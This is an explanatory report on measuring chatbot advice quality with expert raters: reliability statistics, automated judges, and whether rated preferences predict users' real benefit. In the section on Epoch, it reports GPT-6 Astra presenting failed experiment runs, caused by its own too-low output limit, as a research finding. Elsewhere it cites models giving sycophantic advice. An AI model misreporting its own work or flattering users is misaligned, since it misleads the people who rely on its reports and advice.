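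One rating per reply is too few when the individual reply matters. If a hospital wants to approve a particular reply about blood thinners, rating errors on other replies will not cancel out the error on this one. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliable score for this one reply could take a dozen ratings. Riley and colleagues cite a translation study with non-expert raters that needed at least 15 ratings per item to score individual translations well.

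Measuring how much experts disagree takes even more ratings. Suppose one expert in five would call a reply dangerous. For each panel size, the table shows the chance that the panel includes no such expert and the standard error of the panel's estimate of the share of experts who object.

| Ratings of the reply | Chance that nobody objects | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40 percentage points |
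| 3 | 51% | 23 |
| 5 | 33% | 18 |
| 10 | 11% | 13 |
| 25 | 0.4% | 8 |

If one in five experts would object to a reply, a panel of three would approve it unanimously about half the time. A panel of ten would usually include someone who objects, but it could not show with any confidence whether one in five experts objects or one in three. Korn and Welty's advice to use more than ten raters makes the most sense for this kind of question.

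Few teams can afford 25 experts for every reply, but they can begin with one or two and add more for the replies that matter most. A crisis service might collect 25 ratings for the 20 replies it most worries about and single ratings for the rest. It should choose those 20 by subject, because choosing by early disagreement would miss replies that the first two experts happened to approve.

### Asking the same person again

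Only repeat ratings can separate occasion noise from settled differences between raters. Qiu and colleagues have some of the clearest data, although their eight raters were not experts in a particular subject. The raters saw three of their pairs a second time, with the left and right answers swapped and at least 12 other pairs in between.

| Judgement | Identical on the repeat | Average change on the five-point scale |
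|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 |
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 |

The raters agreed with their own earlier scores much more than with one another's. On similarity of meaning, no repeat score changed by more than one point, but two different raters were at least two points apart in 18.5% of comparisons. Those large gaps alone make the average squared difference between raters at least 0.74, compared with 0.21 between a rater's own two scores. Variation in a rater's own scores (occasion noise) therefore accounted for at most about 28% of the disagreement about meaning in these data, and the rest was mostly stable differences between raters.

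The 28% is a rough figure because it comes from only 24 repeats. It may also be too low, because the whole task took about an hour over two rounds and some raters probably remembered a pair they had seen a few minutes earlier.

Smyth and Tsichlaki (2026), in *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, left a longer gap between ratings and got a different result. They collected 60 chatbot answers about the risks and benefits of jaw surgery combined with orthodontic treatment. A consultant orthodontist scored all 60, then scored 20 of them again four weeks later in a new random order. A second researcher independently scored all 60.

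| Measure | Kappa, same rater after four weeks | Kappa, two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Trustworthiness of the information (modified DISCERN) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Overall quality | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The consultant agreed with the second researcher about as well as with their own earlier scores, which suggests that the two raters had similar standards and that much of their disagreement was occasion noise. On accuracy, the consultant agreed better with the second researcher than with their own earlier scores, but with only 20 repeats that could easily be chance. Easy cases may also have raised the agreement between the two raters. For example, Gemini refused to answer three questions, and the team had decided in advance to give refusals the lowest score for accuracy and quality.

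The two results suggest different remedies. If experts consistently disagree with one another, as Qiu and colleagues' raters seem to, a team needs more raters to learn what experts in general think. If most of the disagreement is occasion noise, a second rating from the same expert is nearly as useful as one from another expert, and clearer instructions or more time may help more than either.

Repeat ratings are still too rare to show which pattern is typical of expert panels. Bologna and colleagues had their six physicians rate six answers again at the end of the study, but found the sample too small to support any recommendation. If experts give the same rating again about 80% of the time, a team needs around 60 repeat ratings to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. A panel of 12 could provide these if each expert rated five answers again.

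### Counting the ratings behind an average

The k in ICC(2,k) should be the number of ratings averaged into each score, which can be smaller than the number of people on the panel.

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts score 18 simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions. One language model played the counsellor and another played the client. Each session received eight to ten expert ratings, nine on average, but the published ICC(2,k) uses k = 15. The last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 9.

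| What the experts scored | One rater | Published, k = 15 | Recalculated, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the client's reasons to change | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Responding to the client's reasons not to change | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For empathy, the correction raises the share of error in the average score from 21% to 31%. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that their figures do not directly estimate the reliability of the scores they used, but a reader who sees only "0.79" could easily miss this.

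The same mistake would be worse in a study that double-rates a tenth of its items. If the final results use one rater's score per item, the relevant figure is ICC(2,1), however many people rated the double-rated sample.

In the last row of the table, single-rater reliability is 0.03, so reaching 0.80 would take about 130 ratings per session, which is too many to be practical. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, so the counsellors had hardly any arguments against change to respond to. More realistic clients would probably improve reliability far more cheaply than hiring another hundred raters.

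### Making a budget go further

The easiest improvement is to have the same person judge every system's reply to a request, as the variance formula assumes. If one group of three raters judged the first chatbot and another group judged the second, differences in leniency would no longer cancel out. With a leniency variance of 0.2, the standard error in the three-rater example would rise from 0.22 to 0.43.

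When Riley and colleagues tested this arrangement with the translators, giving one translator all the versions of a document roughly doubled the repeatability of the German rankings compared with random assignment. Adjusting the scores for each translator's average and spread helped when assignment was random, but it made less difference when the same translator had seen every version. Judging replies together can increase contrast effects, so teams should still shuffle the order of the replies.

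Asking raters to choose between two replies can remove more of the noise. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared scores and choices under matched conditions. Fifteen art experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts to a category. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also compared pairs of the same paintings.

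The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from choices than when they came from scores. Kendall's W averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores, which corresponds to average correlations between experts of 0.74 and 0.62.

Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but gave only 250 scores, so errors had far more chance to average out in the comparisons. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage in further tests with equal numbers of judgements. Scores from 1 to 5 also produce many ties among 50 paintings, which may lower the scores' agreement. Comparing two long replies about a medical problem takes longer than comparing two paintings.

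In a study of two chatbots, the rater reads both replies whether choosing between them or scoring each, so the team can ask for a choice and two scores without adding reading. The choice ranks the replies more reliably, and the scores show whether the better one is any good.

Raters can also judge part of a reply. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians individually rated six sentences from each clinical answer. This took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for judging the answer as a whole. Scores based on three of the six sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six, with about half the work.

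That correlation is inflated because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of the sentences in an answer were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all six. Partial rating is also unsafe for finding serious mistakes. If one of the six sentences recommends a dangerous dose, a random sample of three will leave it out half the time. A team that only wants to compare the systems' average correctness can accept this, since the omissions affect all the systems alike.

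### Automated judges with a human-rated sample

Letting a language model do most of the rating offers the largest possible saving. Early results in expert fields were mixed. Bologna and colleagues cite one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time about the correctness of clinical answers, and work by Szymanski and colleagues that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. With Bologna and colleagues' own instructions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. Language models also matched the clinicians' majority verdicts well on VERA-MH's detailed rubric.

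Newer models can still be badly wrong on broad questions of quality. In the summer of 2026, Kiuchi and colleagues had four models score the Japanese counselling sessions three times each. All four rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale. The counsellor model, GPT-4-turbo, had only a minimal instruction in some sessions and in others followed a structured prompt that required it to reflect the client's words before asking questions.

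| Judge | Overall quality, minimal instruction | Overall quality, structured prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 |

The experts clearly preferred the sessions with the structured prompt, but three of the four models gave those sessions lower average scores. Repeating the automated ratings would not have corrected this. Fable 5's scores for overall quality were quite consistent from run to run, with an ICC of 0.81, but they still ranked the two kinds of session in the opposite order from the experts.

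A sample of expert ratings can correct such errors. The automated judge scores every reply, and experts score a random sample. The team then calculates

corrected average = experts' average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on the sample)

The part in brackets shows whether the sample contained unusually good or bad replies, by the judge's scores. The weight w sets how much the team relies on this information. A judge that always scores 1.5 points too high does not change the estimate, because the excess cancels out inside the brackets. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

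If the judge scores a very large number of replies and w is set to its best value, the correction multiplies the variance of the experts' average by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and one expert's rating of the same reply. At ρ = 0.8, 100 expert ratings with the judge are as precise as about 278 without it.

Expert panels will rarely see a gain that large, because experts' ratings are noisy. If a single expert's reliability is 0.25, even an automated judge that gave every reply its true score would have a correlation of only √0.25, or 0.5, with one expert's ratings. The 100 ratings would then be worth about 133. That is still a useful saving, since automated ratings cost very little, but it is far too small to replace the panel.

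The team also needs an expert-rated sample for each system it compares. GPT-5.5 overrated the minimal-instruction sessions by 2.22 points and the structured ones by 0.92. If Kiuchi and colleagues had measured GPT-5.5's error on the structured sessions alone and subtracted 0.92 from every score, the minimal-instruction sessions would still have scored higher, at 3.69 against 3.22.

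## Whether expert preferences hold outside the study

The 161 raters in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred GPT-4o's replies over popular Reddit comments. Concluding from this that people with a problem should ask a chatbot requires four further assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| To other raters | Another panel would prefer the same replies | Trained and general readers can want different things |
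| To other items and models | The preference holds for other requests and newer models | A chatbot may be good on self-discipline and poor on debt |
| To real users | People with the problem would get equally good replies and value them as the raters did | They leave out a key fact, or want comfort instead of a plan |
| To consequences | People who follow the preferred advice end up better off | The advice reads well but does not work |

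A result can hold at some of these steps and fail at others. For example, a preference might hold for every therapist in the country even if the preferred reply helps nobody. A reply that therapists dislike might also help someone get out of bed.

### Reliable scores can still be wrong

High reliability helps a little with the first step. ICC(2,k) treats the raters as a random sample from a larger group, so a high value suggests that other raters from that group would give similar average scores. But panels are rarely random samples. The VERA-MH clinicians, for example, all worked for one company.

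Reliability cannot show that experts' scores predict benefit, but it limits how well they can. Suppose R is the reliability of a panel's average scores, and ρ is the correlation those scores would have with real benefit if they contained no random error. If researchers can measure the benefit perfectly, the correlation they observe is

r = ρ × √R

If ρ is 0.2, doubling the reliability from 0.40 to 0.80 raises r from 0.13 to 0.18, and no number of extra raters can push it above 0.2. For two replies chosen at random, the chance that the one with the higher score is also the more beneficial is

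1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

provided that scores and benefits follow a joint normal distribution. At r = 0.18 the chance is 56%, barely better than tossing a coin, even though a reliability of 0.80 looks excellent in a paper.

### What experts offer that trials cannot

The first argument for relying on experts anyway is that it saves time and money. The Prolific panel needed only short sessions and about $450 in pay. A trial that compared two chatbots by their users' later well-being would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and companies could not practically run one for every new version of a chatbot.

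Experts can also reject bad advice before anyone follows it, and trials that measure outcomes may need them to do so. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o. To protect participants from harmful replies, licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors wrote grading rubrics and rated sample replies. The team trained a small language model on those ratings and used it to screen everything GPT-4o wrote during the trial. A later manual review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such message.

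Comparing average well-being would almost certainly have missed harm this rare. If each of the 22 had lost a full standard deviation of well-being, the sample average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

Users may also like the very thing that is wrong with a reply. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models gave more sycophantic advice than ordinary people did, and that such advice can affect how users feel about their relationships. A therapist may notice that a reply sides with the user too readily, while the user just feels understood.

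### Two rankings of the same models

Results can change when raters judge different items, even if the raters are experienced professionals. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of rubric items its work meets, using the standards Epoch applies to employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%.

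The next versions did not tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% with hand grading, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and that none of six models met the employee standard. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

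Hand grading can catch faults that an automatic test would miss. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An expert in this work would spot the mistake, but a program that checks for a complete report might not.

The 17-point gap is uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that each model in the October round had one attempt at each of 11 tasks. If the November round was the same size and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 34 points. The reliability of the result also depends on how many people graded each piece of work and whether they knew which model had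 produced it, since one grader's dislike of a model's style could lower its score on every task.

A different set of tasks produced a different winner in the same month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design, but found it poor at software engineering. Both rankings could be accurate for their own tasks. The choice of tasks also affects how good models look overall. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so its averages cover only work that is still hard for models.

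### Changing the question

In the second study of *When AI Gives Advice*, edited Reddit comments ranked first overall, but edited GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. The researchers conclude that small changes in the question can reorder the results. The difference could also be due to chance, but the two questions are about different things. A kind word from someone who has had the same problem may help most tonight, but a detailed plan may help more over several months. If a developer trained a chatbot on such rankings, the choice of question could determine which kind of reply it learned to write.

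Raters asked about long-term benefit see only the reply, so their ratings are predictions of that benefit rather than measurements of it. A coach who has watched hundreds of people try to change their habits may predict well, but nobody compared the raters' predictions with what happened to the people who had asked for help.

### What length gives away

A reply's length can reveal its source, and it can also make the reply look better to someone who doesn't know the source. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answered 15 common health questions, first with their usual resources and then with help from ChatGPT-3.5. Three doctors and a nurse rated the 1,080 replies blind and scored the ChatGPT-assisted ones higher on all six measures, including accuracy, empathy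 and safety. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same question a second time.

The assisted replies averaged about 120 words and the others about 75. The published confidence intervals imply that lengths varied a lot within each group, so a rater who always guessed that the longer of two replies was the assisted one would have been right only about two-thirds of the time. Length alone was a weak clue, but combined with ChatGPT's tone and layout it may have been a good one. The simplest way to find out is to ask raters to guess each reply's source after scoring it.

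Raters who never thought about ChatGPT could still have rewarded the extra words. The largest gains were in completeness, empathy and overall preference, and a longer reply has more room to be complete and kind. These are the values of Fleiss' kappa for three of the six measures:

| Measure | Assisted replies | Unassisted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Completeness | 0.71 | 0.66 |
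| Safety | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The clinicians agreed most on overall preference and completeness, which length can easily affect, and least on safety, which matters most if a patient acts on the advice. Safety scores clustered at 4 and 5, so the restricted range may explain some of the low agreement. But a reader who saw only the 0.77 could overestimate how much the panel had settled.

### From raters to users

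Eight women who use the health service behind the Lagos study also compared 128 pairs of replies, and they broadly agreed with the clinicians. They found the ChatGPT-assisted reply more trustworthy 60.0% of the time and easier to understand 57.6% of the time. Their preference was strongest when a community health worker had written the reply. When a doctor had written it, ChatGPT's help made little difference to them, and they found the assisted version more caring only 51.8% of the time.

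Users may also want a different kind of adviser from the one experts would choose. *When AI Gives Advice* surveyed 148 undergraduates about possible AI advisers. Many preferred to discuss a personal problem with a friend-like chatbot, or an ordinary commercial one, rather than one designed as a coach. The raters had favoured GPT-4o's structured, coach-like replies, but a student who wants to talk to a friend might not finish reading one.

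In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), ordinary readers preferred a financial planner's style of advice to an AI assistant's or an online forum's, even without labels showing the source. The 285 participants rated advice written in the three styles, then ranked all three on a new scenario. But an AI wrote the assistant's version and the researchers wrote the other two, so readers may have been responding to human writing in general. Participants also reported only whether they would feel comfortable following the advice, with no money at risk.

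In one study, raters preferred AI replies to Reddit users' comments, while in the other they preferred a planner's style to an AI's. "People prefer AI advice" therefore means little unless we know what the AI advice was compared with.

Another weakness of users' ratings is that they partly reflect what people expected. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six models to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a page about the model. A third read an accurate description, a third read that they had a worse model than they did, and a third read that they had a better one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have believed it was GPT-5.

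Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of their work depended on the model they actually used, not on the description. Changes in their opinion of the model were related to whether it had met their expectations (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two scales), not to the quality of the work (−0.01 and 0.11). The study had only 162 people, so it could have missed a small effect of quality. The same people also reported both their expectations and their opinions in questionnaires, which tends to make the two match.

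Blinding keeps a misleading product page from influencing expert panels, but experts who recognise a chatbot's style can still be swayed by their expectations. Unblinded users are even more exposed to bias, so asking for their opinions cannot replace finding out what happens to them.

Real users also have to write the question themselves. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people had to identify the likely condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do. The University of Oxford concludes from the study that chatbots can give inaccurate and inconsistent advice to people who ask about their symptoms. The participants were not actually ill, but they had to use the chatbot themselves, which a panel does not test when it reads one finished answer to a well-written question.

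### Does advice that seems persuasive persuade?

People who design health campaigns have long faced the same problem when they show draft messages to a test audience, ask how convincing each one seems, and run the one with the best score. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, supports this practice. Across 40 results, the correlation between how effective people found a message and their attitude to what it recommended was 0.41, after correcting for measurement error. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* adds evidence from two surveys, of 202 and 204 people, that finding a message effective leads to persuasion rather than the reverse.

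After re-examining this evidence, O'Keefe (2019), in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures*, argues that the usual correlations do not answer the campaign's question. They show that people who find a message convincing tend to hold a more favourable attitude. A campaign needs to know whether the message with the higher rating is the one that persuades more. In this invented example, three people read message A and three others read message B:

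| Message | How convincing the readers found it | Their attitude afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 (average 5) | 3, 4, 5 (average 4) |
| B | 3, 4, 5 (average 4) | 4, 5, 6 (average 5) |

Across the six people, the correlation between the two scores is 0.45, slightly above the figure in the meta-analysis. But the campaign would choose message A, even though message B persuades more. A correlation like this can arise because people who already agree with a message find it convincing and report a favourable attitude, whichever version they read.

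A proper test would take many pairs of messages and count how often the higher-rated one changed more minds. Even if the correlation between messages were 0.41, the higher-rated message would be more persuasive in only about 63% of pairs. That is useful if a team has nothing better, but the team would still choose the wrong message in about 37% of pairs. Expert raters of advice have a harder task, because they have to guess how a reply would affect someone else, and whether it would help as well as persuade.

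### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Experts rarely judge the same items both before and after someone has tried them out. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, arranged this for research ideas, some by human experts and some by a language model. They recruited 43 researchers, assigned each an idea at random, and had them carry it out. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the study developed, lists the changes in score:

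| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher on effectiveness than the human ones, at 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, at 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference was not statistically significant. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures.

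The reviewers overrated mainly the AI's ideas. If they had overrated every idea by the same amount, the comparison between AI and human ideas would still hold. Si and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the researchers had changed the ideas while carrying them out. They point out that reviewers of a finished project always look at the experimental results, while reviewers of a proposal often have to speculate.

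Chatbot advice could mislead experts in the same way. A numbered plan for getting up at six, exercising and writing a journal may look thorough but be impractical for someone with two small children. The evidence is indirect because it comes from research projects, not personal advice. It also covers only 43 projects, and the later scores were still expert opinions. But those opinions took account of what had happened, which a panel reading unused advice cannot do.

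### Following the advice

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is a more direct test. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight versions were about the chosen topic and differed in whether they included extra safety instructions, a request for practical steps, and access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about their hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

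Of the people who had discussed a personal topic, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also picked up a few suggestions. Giving GPT-4o personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Getting personal advice lowered participants' well-being for a while, but by the follow-up it was no better or worse than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. However, participants whose chatbot had their personal details reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot did not.

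Experts in *When AI Gives Advice* had ranked the same model first for long-term benefit. The two results are compatible, because the best of four replies may still not improve anyone's well-being. The ranking alone is not enough evidence that the advice brings long-term benefit.

The trial does not show that the advice was useless. Someone who finally books a dental appointment has benefited, even if their score on a general well-being questionnaire doesn't change. The control group also had a pleasant conversation and some suggestions to try, so the trial cannot show how either group would compare with people who never used a chatbot. If the nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had roughly 256 people, and a simple comparison could easily have missed a benefit smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. People may also have said they followed advice when they hadn't.

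The trial does show that willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of its value. *When AI Gives Advice* included a statement about likely effectiveness partly because earlier research had linked perceived effectiveness to whether people take up advice. Even if that link is sound, it doesn't show that the advice helps. People are somewhat critical, however. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were bad.

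### Cheaper ways to measure consequences

In some fields, researchers can calculate what would happen to people who followed the advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed the models' answers under realistic job and investment conditions. According to MIT Sloan, 1,000 adults wrote requests, the simulated lives ran from age 22 to 89, and the team repeated the exercise with detailed prompts like those an academic would write. This method tests both the questions real people ask and the consequences of the answers, without risking anyone's savings. Kapadia and colleagues report that the advice broadly follows established financial principles but is less reliable on points that depend on a household's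 circumstances.

Nobody has a comparable model of what happens to a person who takes advice about loneliness or self-discipline, but a team could test expert preferences on those subjects directly. Experts would first screen out dangerous replies, then choose the better of two safe ones for each of several hundred common problems. People with those problems would randomly receive either the reply the experts preferred or the one they rejected, and report a month later whether the problem had improved.

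The average difference between the two groups would show how much the experts' choices benefit the people who take the advice. With about 3,100 people, a third more than in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.1 standard deviations. If the difference were close to zero, experts would still be needed to catch dangerous replies, but there would be little reason to choose a chatbot based on their preferences among safe replies.
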